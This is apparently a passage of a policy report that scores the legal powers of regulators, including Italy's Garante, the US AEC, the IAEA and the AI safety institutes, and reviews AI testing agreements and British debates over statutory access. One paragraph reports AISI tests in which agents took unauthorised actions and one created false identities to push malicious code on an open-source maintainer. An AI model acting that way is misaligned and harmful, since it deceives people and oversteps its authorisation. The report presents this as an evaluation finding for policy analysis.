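A minimum rule scores each body by its weakest answer. It puts the Inspectorate ahead, 1 to 0, and exposes the Bureau's missing right of access. But it also gives the Bureau the same score as a body with no powers, so abolishing the Bureau's fines would not change its score. The rule can also be too harsh, because a regulator with no express right to see a model may still get to see it if it can keep the model off the market until the developer cooperates.

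The unsummed profile keeps all six answers. One body can safely be ranked above another only if it does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. Neither of these two meets that test, so neither should be ranked above the other overall. The Inspectorate is the better choice for someone worried about hidden capabilities, while the Bureau may be more useful against a harm that is already public.

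### Italy's order against ChatGPT, March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation based on press reports. The Garante's president issued an urgent order ten days after the bug, provisionally limiting OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy.

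The Garante described its four concerns in a later decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had not properly informed people that it was collecting their data, and had no evident legal basis for training its models on that data. Some of what ChatGPT wrote about people was false. The service was meant for users over 13, but OpenAI did not check their age.

The order gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy and told the authority it was willing to cooperate. The Garante had restricted only data processing, but ChatGPT cannot answer someone in Italy without processing what that person types.

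This is the Garante's profile on the day of the order:

| Question | Answer on 30 March 2023 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The GDPR and Italy's privacy code of 2003 | 2 |
| Whom it binds | Companies that offer services to people in Italy and process their data, wherever the company is based | 2 |
| Compelled access | Information on demand; also entry to premises, though OpenAI had none in Italy | 2 |
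| Power to stop | Its own order to limit or ban data processing | 2 |
| Penalties | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 |
| Ease of withdrawal | The EU would have to amend the GDPR | 2 |

The urgent order was less secure than the power to issue it, because the president had acted alone and the order would have lapsed if the full board had not ratified it within 30 days.

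The Garante gets full marks on every question, but only for its powers over personal data. It could not have used those powers to stop a model on the grounds that it helped people make chemical weapons.

Italy created the Garante by a law of December 1996. The power it later used against OpenAI comes from an EU law enacted in 2016 and in effect since 2018. In February 2023 the Garante banned an AI chatbot app called Replika, according to Techyes' *Italian regulators order ChatGPT ban over alleged violation of data privacy laws*. It issued its order against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT and seven months before the British government announced its AI Safety Institute. The order added nothing to a count of bodies founded, because an existing body issued it under an existing law.

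### Nine conditions, a fine and an annulment

On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. Seven were due by 30 April, including a clear privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check based on the user's stated age. The other two were a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media. On 28 April OpenAI said it had met the first seven, and the Garante let ChatGPT return, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

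The Garante used its power to compel information. It sent OpenAI formal requests in April and October 2023, and the company described where its training data came from and how it tried to filter out personal details. The Garante did not need to test the model to get this information.

For the media campaign, OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and pointed to an interview with one of its executives. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand, as the order required. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023. It imposed €9 million for failings over legal basis, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 for not notifying it of the data breach. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for disobeying the order to run the campaign, which is the kind of penalty the fifth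 question covers. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

OpenAI challenged the fine in court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended it on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026), ruling at first instance, annulled the whole decision that had imposed the fine, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The outcome depended on which country's regulator was in charge. Under the GDPR, a company with a main or single base in the EU normally deals with the regulator of the country where that base is. OpenAI had none when ChatGPT launched, so every national regulator could act. On 15 February 2024, the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in Ireland as its EU base. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it sent Ireland only the file on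 false statements about people, which it regarded as a continuing violation. But the court held that the Garante, which had lawfully opened the case in January 2024, should have handed all of it over in February because it had not yet reached a final decision.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), called the annulment a procedural defeat that amounted in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is true of the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe and summarized the result as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". But the judgment annulled only the 2024 decision. The March 2023 order had already taken ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month, and OpenAI had changed its privacy notice and age checks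 to restore the service.

The Garante's profile therefore needs two corrections. The entry for penalties should read "used November 2024, annulled March 2026", because the date of first use alone would be misleading. The answer to the second question also changed in February 2024, although no legislature had amended the law. From then on, the Irish regulator led on cross-border cases against OpenAI, and the Garante kept only exceptional powers, such as urgent provisional measures.

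The Garante could still act first against companies without an EU base. At the start of 2025, it limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that Garante Privacy (2026) said had attracted millions of downloads within days.

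## What nuclear bodies could compel from 1946

The AEC's powers came from a law about atomic energy itself, whereas Italy's Garante could act against ChatGPT only because the chatbot processed personal data. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US Congress gave the AEC the country's fissionable material and authority over much of what private people might do in the field, from shipping uranium to patenting an invention. International bodies began with far less power, and the first, UNAEC, never gained any power to compel.

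### Material, plants and ore

Fissionable material had the strictest rules. Section 5(a)(2) gave the AEC ownership of it. Section 5(a)(3) banned unauthorised possession and transfers, and all imports and exports. It also barred anyone from taking part, even indirectly, in producing the material outside the United States, so an American company could not lawfully help a foreign government make plutonium.

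The AEC could distribute material to researchers, hospitals and licensed users while keeping title to it, but section 5(a)(4) forbade it to give any applicant enough for a weapon. It also had to recall material from anyone who broke its safety standards or used it for a purpose not disclosed in their application.

Section 4 allowed private owners to keep only small production plants that were useful for research. Section 4(e) required a licence to build, transfer or acquire production equipment, except for research. Section 18(g) defined "facilities" to include their important, specially designed components, so a firm might need a licence to sell a single part.

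Private people could own ordinary uranium and thorium, which were classed as "source material", but section 5(b)(2) required a licence to transfer, receive or export it once mined, except in unimportant quantities. The AEC could demand reports from anyone who held, refined or shipped source material. Under section 5(b)(5) it could requisition supplies, or land containing deposits, for compensation. An owner who thought the compensation too low received half the sum offered and could sue for more.

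Congress barred the Atomic Energy Commission from demanding reports on ore still in the ground, or on quantities so small that the paperwork would discourage independent prospectors. The country needed those prospectors. According to the commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948), most of the uranium in the American programme had come from foreign deposits richer than any in the United States.

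Section 7 covered uses of atomic energy, such as generating electricity. A user needed a licence, which the AEC could issue only after reporting on the likely social, political, economic and international effects of that use and giving Congress ninety days in session to consider the report. A section 7 licence also could not cover an activity that produced fissionable material, even as a by-product. This ruled out almost any private nuclear power station, because uranium reactors normally produce plutonium as they run.

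### Secrets and patents

The AEC also controlled information. Section 10(b) defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, or on using that material to generate power. Information on these subjects was restricted automatically, without anyone having to classify it, until the AEC decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers later called such information "born secret" because it was restricted as soon as someone thought of it, even a physicist working alone.

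Under section 10(b), disclosing restricted data was a crime if the person intended to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or had reason to believe the data would serve either purpose. Possessing or discussing the data was not in itself a crime. The AEC could not bring a prosecution, because only the Attorney General could order one, after advising the AEC.

Anyone who needed access to restricted data through an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) contract or licence first had to undergo an FBI investigation of their "character, associations, and loyalty". The AEC reported that the FBI had completed more than 40,000 of these investigations by early 1948. Section 10(a) also prohibited exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The prohibition applied even to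 Britain and Canada, which had helped develop the wartime bomb.

The patent rules in section 11 were nearly as sweeping. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and compensated the holders of existing ones. Anyone who made a discovery useful for either purpose had to report it to the AEC, normally within sixty days, unless they had described it in a patent application. The AEC could also declare a patent on a peaceful invention "affected with the public interest" and let its licensees use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and the patent's owner could not get a court to stop them.

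### Inspections, subpoenas and penalties

Under section 10(c), the AEC could require records and reports from researchers and from anyone with a section 7 licence, and could inspect their work. If a research project produced fissionable material, the AEC had to inspect it frequently. Under section 5(b)(6), it could also inspect uranium deposits and supplies without the owner's consent, but it needed consent to drill or dig.

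Section 12(a)(3) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) subpoena any person to testify or produce documents. Witnesses could not refuse to testify on the ground that they might incriminate themselves, but those who claimed that privilege received immunity. If someone ignored a subpoena, the AEC had to ask a district court to enforce it, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt.

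The maximum penalties depended on the offence and on what the offender intended:

| Offence | Ordinary maximum | Maximum with intent to injure the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised production, possession, plant ownership or weapon-making (sections 4(b), 4(e), 5(a)(3), 6(b)) | 5 years and $10,000 | Death or life imprisonment |
| Disclosing restricted data with reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation (section 10(b)) | 10 years and $10,000 | Death or life imprisonment |
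| Other wilful violations, including of the AEC's rules on reports, inspections and safety | 2 years and $5,000 | 20 years and $20,000 |

A judge could impose death or life imprisonment only if the jury recommended it. Someone who meant to help a foreign nation, but not to injure the United States, faced at most 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, but prosecutors had charged them under the Espionage Act of 1917, not these provisions, for conduct that began during the war.

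The AEC's everyday authority depended more on the lesser penalties. A mining company could be convicted of a crime for refusing to file a report on its uranium, and section 16(c) also let the AEC ask a court to order compliance.

### The AEC's profile and its four dates

On 1 January 1947, when the AEC took over the American nuclear programme, its authority profile was as follows:

| Question | Answer | Mark |
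|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | 2 |
| Whom it binds | Every person and company under US jurisdiction, and other federal agencies (section 18(c)) | 2 |
| Compelled access | Reports, subpoenas and inspections, some without consent (sections 5(b), 10(c), 12(a)(3)) | 2 |
| Power to stop | It could refuse or revoke licences and recall material itself; for other violations it could seek a court order (sections 5, 7(c), 16(c)) | 2 |
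| Penalties | Prison, and death for some offences (sections 10(b), 16) | 2 |
| Ease of withdrawal | Congress would have to change the law, or the United States would have to enter a treaty that overrode it (section 8) | 2 |

The AEC scores 2, the highest mark, on every question, as the Garante did for personal data in 2023. The Garante could order a company to stop, but it never owned anyone's data, whereas the AEC owned the companies' raw material. The scores don't show this difference, so it has to be explained in the written answers.

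President Truman founded the AEC and enacted its powers with one signature on 1 August 1946, which settles two of the four dates. It is less clear when the powers took effect. The Nuclear Museum gives January 1947, when the AEC began to run the programme. But the Act has no clause postponing its general effect, and section 5(a)(3) allowed only sixty days from the "effective date" before unauthorised possession became a crime. A researcher profiling the AEC in October 1946 should therefore have recorded its powers as "in effect", even though it had no members to use them.

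Truman named the five commissioners on 28 October, and they first met on 13 November, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's first report to Congress (1947). The War Department kept running the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation that had built the bomb, until the end of the year.

The handover from the Manhattan Engineer District to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took effect at midnight on 31 December 1946. Truman's *Executive Order 9816*, published by the Truman Library, gave the AEC all government-owned atomic weapons, fissionable material and production plants, along with patents, contracts and civilian staff. The War Department could ask to keep particular items of the district's other property, and the President would settle any disagreement. In December the district employed more than 5,000 people directly, and its contractors employed more than 50,000 others.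 The Senate did not confirm the AEC's commissioners until 9 April 1947, three months after the AEC took ownership of the weapons.

The AEC first used its various powers on different dates. It began acting as an owner on 1 January 1947. Its earliest known regulations, which covered source material, took effect on 31 March, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947). Until then, a temporary federal office kept up the wartime controls on uranium. The March date is when the AEC first regulated, not when it first enforced a rule against somebody.

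### Limits on the AEC

The President decided what happened to the weapons the AEC made. Under section 6, the AEC could produce them only with his express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. He also set how much fissionable material the AEC should produce, and could order it to hand weapons to the armed forces. A Military Liaison Committee of army and navy officers advised the AEC. According to the Nuclear Museum, the committee had no final authority, but if it objected to a decision, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take the dispute to the President.

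The Act also stopped at the limits of American jurisdiction, so it had no force against the Soviet bomb programme.

Most of what the AEC supervised was its own. Section 18(c) excluded the AEC and its officers from the Act's definition of a "person", so the prohibitions on owning plants and producing material didn't apply to them. After its first year, the AEC reported that production took about 70 per cent of the programme's construction spending and 80 per cent of its operating spending. In July 1948 Truman cited the Act as evidence of the nation's "devotion to peace and social progress" (Truman Library, 1948). The Act did put civilians in charge of the bomb, but their main work was producing material for more bombs.

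Private contractors did the day-to-day work. General Electric ran the plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State, and Carbide and Carbon Chemicals separated uranium-235 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. By July 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had more than 100 contractors and operated none of its major production or research programmes directly. Production contracts had to allow frequent inspection and forbid unauthorised subcontracting, so the AEC could control these companies through its contracts and its ownership of the plants, as well as through the criminal law.

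That gave the AEC more leverage than an ordinary regulator has, but also a reason to be lenient, since a safety rule that slowed down a plant would slow down the AEC's own output. The private nuclear industry barely existed in 1947, so there were few independent companies to license. The AEC's full marks therefore reflect licensing powers it had little chance to use.

### Private reactors under licence

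The US Congress made that industry possible with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which became law on 30 August. The 1946 Act had kept private companies out of nuclear power by reserving all significant production plants for the AEC. Section 41 of the new Act exempted plants that the AEC had licensed, so a company could own a reactor, but section 101 made it unlawful to do so without a licence.

The AEC could license reactors by two main routes. Section 104 covered medical reactors, research reactors and plants meant to demonstrate that a design was practical. Before granting a full commercial licence under section 103, the AEC had to find in writing that the type of reactor had practical value. A commercial licence could last up to forty years, but a company under foreign control could not hold one. The AEC could also regulate a reactor's design, location and operation, and inspect it.

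Congress also told the AEC to regulate demonstration reactors as lightly as its duties on safety and security allowed. The six questions do not cover this legal limit on how the AEC used its powers. The AEC still gets full marks under the 1954 Act, because it could refuse a licence, enter a site and ask for criminal charges. Judging how well it used those powers on reactor safety requires looking at what it did.

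Under section 52 of the 1954 Act, the United States still owned all fissionable material in the country, which the Act renamed "special nuclear material". A power company could use it as fuel under licence, for a charge, but could not own it. Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, and section 52 no longer appears in the 2009 edition of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Regulatory Legislation*.

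Buck, a historian at the US Department of Energy, credits the 1954 Act with making a nuclear industry possible. She dates the AEC's stewardship of the programme from the signing of the 1946 Act until President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The 1974 law split up the AEC and gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The 1954 arrangement is the more useful precedent for AI because the government held binding authority over machines it did not own, as any regulator of frontier developers would.

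### UNAEC and the Baruch Plan

The UN General Assembly founded the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on 24 January 1946, six months before Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act. It asked the commission for proposals on four subjects: exchanging scientific information, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals, and using inspection and other safeguards to protect states that complied. UNAEC reported to the Security Council and could not order a government to do anything. Any scheme it devised would bind only the states that later agreed to it.

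In June 1946, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, made the most ambitious proposal, an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity potentially dangerous to world security. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and its staff would have the right to enter every country. These were roughly the powers Congress was about to give the AEC, extended to the whole world.

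Baruch also wanted swift and certain punishment for possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. He left the exact penalties to negotiation but insisted that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape them.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about sequence as much as inspection. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty that first banned the weapons and required existing stocks to be destroyed within three months, and it refused to give up the veto. Each side's proposal put the greater risk on the other, since the American plan would have made the Soviet Union admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the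 Soviet plan would have made the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check Soviet laboratories.

The AEC had an interest in the outcome of the negotiations over international control. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, called on Baruch two days after his own appointment, and the AEC set up informal liaison with the American delegation. Section 8 of the 1946 Act provided that a later treaty would override any conflicting part of the Act, so Congress had prepared for an international authority to take over some of the AEC's powers.

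No such treaty followed. UNAEC approved a report based on the American plan in the last days of 1946, just as the AEC was taking over the Manhattan Project. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan still needed Soviet agreement. The founding count includes UNAEC as one international body for 1946, but UNAEC reported an impasse in May 1948 and suspended its work in 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved it in January 1952.

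### The IAEA's inspection rights, from 1957 to 1997

The next attempt began with trade. The 1946 Act had forbidden the AEC to supply fissionable material to foreign governments, but section 54 of the 1954 Act let it supply countries that had signed an agreement for cooperation with the United States. Suppliers of fuel and reactors wanted assurance that their customers were not building bombs, and providing it became one of the IAEA's jobs.

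The IAEA's statute came into force on 29 July 1957. It gave inspectors broad rights, including access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. But these rights applied only to projects that the agency had assisted or that governments had asked it to safeguard, so a state that built a reactor without the agency's help did not have to accept inspections.

In 1959, Japan became the first country to accept IAEA safeguards when it obtained uranium for a research reactor through the agency. Safeguards agreements at the time covered particular items, so a country could open one reactor to inspectors and keep another closed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that the IAEA had no right to inspect.

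The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 5 March 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It exempted the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967, and it did not bind India, Israel or Pakistan, which never joined.

Members still had to turn that duty into individual agreements with the IAEA. The agency settled a model text in 1971, and Finland's agreement, the first, took effect in February 1972. Under these comprehensive safeguards agreements, a state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check its accounts. Routine inspections cover agreed points in the plants the state has declared. The state can object to individual inspectors. It can also leave the treaty on three months' notice, under the same "supreme interests" clause as the 1963 test ban.

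This left a gap, because a government that wanted to cheat would not declare the plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site IAEA inspectors regularly visited.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts the protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes at two hours' notice, and can take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. Adoption is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. Iran signed one in 2003 and has applied it for two periods, the second ending in 2021,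 without ratifying it.

The same six questions give these marks:

| Question | UNAEC, 1946 | IAEA under its statute, 1957 | IAEA under a comprehensive agreement, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | UN resolution asking for proposals: 0 | Treaty: 2 | Treaty: 2 |
| Whom it binds | Nobody: 0 | States that ask for help or safeguards: 0 | Treaty members without nuclear weapons: 1 |
| Compelled access | None: 0 | Entry to the projects covered: 2 | Entry to declared plants: 2 |
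| Power to stop | None: 0 | Conditions on its own assistance: 1 | Unchanged: 1 |
| Penalties | None: 0 | Loss of assistance or membership rights: 1 | Unchanged: 1 |
| Ease of withdrawal | Nothing to withdraw from: 0 | On notice, after the first five years: 1 | Three months' notice: 1 |

Marks out of 2 are too coarse to show an institution gaining powers gradually. Only one mark changes between 1957 and 1972, although inspections expanded from a few projects to whole national programmes. The Additional Protocol would not change any marks, since access already has the top one. The penalties are also milder than a mark of 1 suggests, because the IAEA cannot fine anyone. Its strongest step is to report a state to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

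Under the 1972 agreements, the IAEA can request a special inspection if a state's information is inadequate, and the inspection may extend beyond declared plants. The agency is known to have used this procedure only twice to pursue undeclared activity. Romania invited the first of these inspections in 1992, after its communist government fell, to reveal past violations.

In the second case, in February 1993, the IAEA asked to see two sites at North Korea's Yongbyon complex, where it suspected the government was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, announced it again in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. By contrast, an American company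 that refused an AEC inspection in 1947 could not have escaped the law by giving notice.

Binding nuclear authority came faster within the United States than between countries. Congress could bind people without their consent, and did so with one statute a year after Hiroshima. The IAEA needed each government's consent at every step, and did not get broad rights to look for hidden nuclear work until the 1990s. Western Europe is a partial exception. Six countries founded Euratom, a nuclear community whose treaty took effect in January 1958. The treaty gave Euratom ownership of civil fissile material, inspectors with a right of entry, and the power to sanction companies. But the six were already political allies, and they exempted material intended for defence. One of them, France, tested its first atomic bomb in 1960.

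## What AI safety institutes could require of developers

The AI safety institutes have little or no legal power over developers, just as UNAEC had little or none over the Soviet Union. However, companies let the British and American institutes test models before their public release, whereas UNAEC never gained access to Soviet laboratories. The institutes' authority profiles are easy to complete because there are so few legal powers to record, but the value of this voluntary access is harder to judge.

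### Founding documents and profiles

The UK government founded its institute with a policy paper presented to Parliament in November 2023. It wrote that the institute "will not determine government regulation" and would set up channels for sharing information "on a voluntary basis". The government also explained that the country needed a public tester because most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, where nobody outside could verify the results, yet the institute could check those results only if the companies agreed.

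When the Commerce Department turned the US institute into CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to help industry develop voluntary standards and to establish "voluntary agreements" with developers, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the department's description of CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government". That role does not make the centre an inspector, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the body under its current name, uses the same phrase but says the centre now handles "commercial SI systems", short for super intelligence. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September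 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which probably explains the new wording.

The evidence for Japan is thinner. It rests on IAPS's finding that none of the first three institutes had regulatory powers, but IAPS wrote its account in 2024 and called it "a simplified snapshot".

| Question | UK institute | US institute | Japanese institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Policy paper: 0 | Commerce Department mandate: 0 | Unclear |
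| Whom it binds | Volunteers only: 0 | Volunteers only: 0 | Volunteers only: 0 |
| Compelled access | None: 0 | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Power to stop | None: 0 | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Penalties | None: 0 | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Ease of withdrawal | A developer can leave at will: 0 | A developer can leave at will: 0 | A developer can leave at will: 0 |

Of the four dates in a profile, only the founding date applies to AI safety institutes. The dates when a binding power was enacted, took effect and was used stay blank because the institutes have no such power.

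Less is certain about similar bodies elsewhere:

| Body | Regulatory powers | Reason for the entry |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | It is a regulator, and its standards feed into a wider regulatory process |
| Institutes in Canada, France and Singapore | Unclear | IAPS compared them with the first three but listed "no regulatory powers" only for those three |
| Institutes in South Korea, India and Australia | Unclear | Their governments founded or announced them after the IAPS comparison |

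The unclear entries are probably zeros for compelled access. In July 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that to his knowledge no country outside the United States was getting models before release because of a statute (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He had an interest in saying so because he was defending a system without such a statute, but the claim would be easy to refute if it were false.

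### What a voluntary agreement covers

The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Presumably, a developer could also ask for new terms.

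The agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. Experts from other parts of the US government can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. This matters because evaluators may need to compare a model's answers with secret information to judge whether it could help build a weapon. The UK government gave the same reason in 2023 for having a state body do this work.

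To judge a planned release, evaluators need both a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards, to measure its capabilities, and the final version, to test whether its safeguards hold. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters may block others. Evaluators who test only that version learn how well the safeguards work but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. NIST reported that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

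AISI, the British institute, has had similar access. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) described tests that AISI ran between 25 and 28 July on AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out long tasks. AISI connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent running on Mythos 5 created false online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. The tests are a poor guide to everyday behaviour because ordinary customers do not get models in this state. However, a developer that wanted to hide its model's worst behaviour would be unlikely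 to have allowed them.

NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that had not been released. The total combines tests done before and after release. The announcement does not give the number of different models tested, the problems CAISI found or the changes developers made as a result. The figure shows that CAISI was busy and that companies kept cooperating, but it is little evidence of whether the testing made any model safer.

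The announcement includes no rule on who may publish the results. The British founding paper left the institute to share its findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public. Some of AISI's results appear in what Narayan called "safety cards", the documents in which developers describe the testing of a new model. Many readers therefore learn about the government's tests from the developers whose models it tested. The July results show that unflattering findings about named models can still become public.

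A developer that declines to take part faces no legal consequence. After reports in 2024 that companies had not given the British institute the access it wanted, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report its justification. Bad publicity can hurt a company, but it would not count as a penalty in an authority profile. Ministers would also have to embarrass a company whose help they would want with its next model.

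### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump set up another voluntary route for government review of AI models when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*, he had postponed an earlier version in May because he thought it "gets in the way" of the American lead over China. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final text cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30.

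Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a scheme that would work as follows:

1. The government runs a classified process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
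2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

CBS News and Taft both described this as a preview before public release, but the order counts the 30 days back from when partners get access. If partners get a model a month before everyone else, officials could see it two months before the public does. However, the order sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by offering a single day. The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen.

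The order imposes duties on officials, not on developers. The binding directives it calls for concern the defence of the government's own computer systems. Under section 3(c), nobody may read the scheme as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause stops an agency from claiming that the order created such a requirement, but it doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law.

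CAISI does not appear in the text. The Treasury, the Department of War through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency are in charge of the scheme. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The President put these other agencies in charge of a separate form of early access a month after NIST announced CAISI's new agreements.

### The British dispute over statutory powers

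During 2026, Britain debated whether to replace voluntary access to models with a legal right. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, put the critics' case to Narayan on 8 July. He mistakenly claimed that AISI was testing none of the new models because it had no power to demand them. Narayan replied that AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that no other country outside the United States could do so before release. Britain had this access, he said, "as a result of capability, not statute". He did not rule out legislation, but he wanted to weigh any change against the results of the existing system.

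Maynard made a better point when he said that AISI had been unable to verify whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, and that its tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had produced only interim results in "a compressed testing window". Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models, and offered the committee more detail on what he called a "pretty full set" of tests. But he did not say whether AISI had verified GPT-5.5's final configuration or had enough time to test the other two models. He agreed with Maynard's suggestion that Britain could not prevent a release, saying "We cannot stop those models".

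Five days later, the Ada Lovelace Institute renewed its call for compulsory access. It wanted a dedicated regulator that could also set conditions for public release and step in when someone identified a harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute praised AISI's technical ability but found AISI disconnected from regulatory action. That criticism would apply even if every developer cooperated fully, because AISI would still have to rely on the company to act on any serious danger it found.

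In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, also asked for a statutory body that could impose sanctions. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported the committee's view that British regulators could not test an AI system before release or block one that posed unacceptable risks.

The most detailed criticism came on 18 November from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had questioned Narayan under a shorter name. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in British safeguards. Three match zeros in AISI's profile: no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also found no agreed definition of unacceptable harm, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no requirement for safety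 evidence before release. It wanted tighter controls on training and internal use, better safeguards for irreversible releases, clearer liability, and more protection for whistleblowers.

A definition of harm may be the hardest of these to supply. A regulator cannot sensibly use a power to stop a model until somebody has decided which risks are too great. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but each company applies its own threshold, as under the Seoul commitments. The committee wanted ministers to set the limits, with AISI supplying the technical evidence.

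It also asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and for a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator would be able to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody could control. With those powers, it would score well on most of the six questions.

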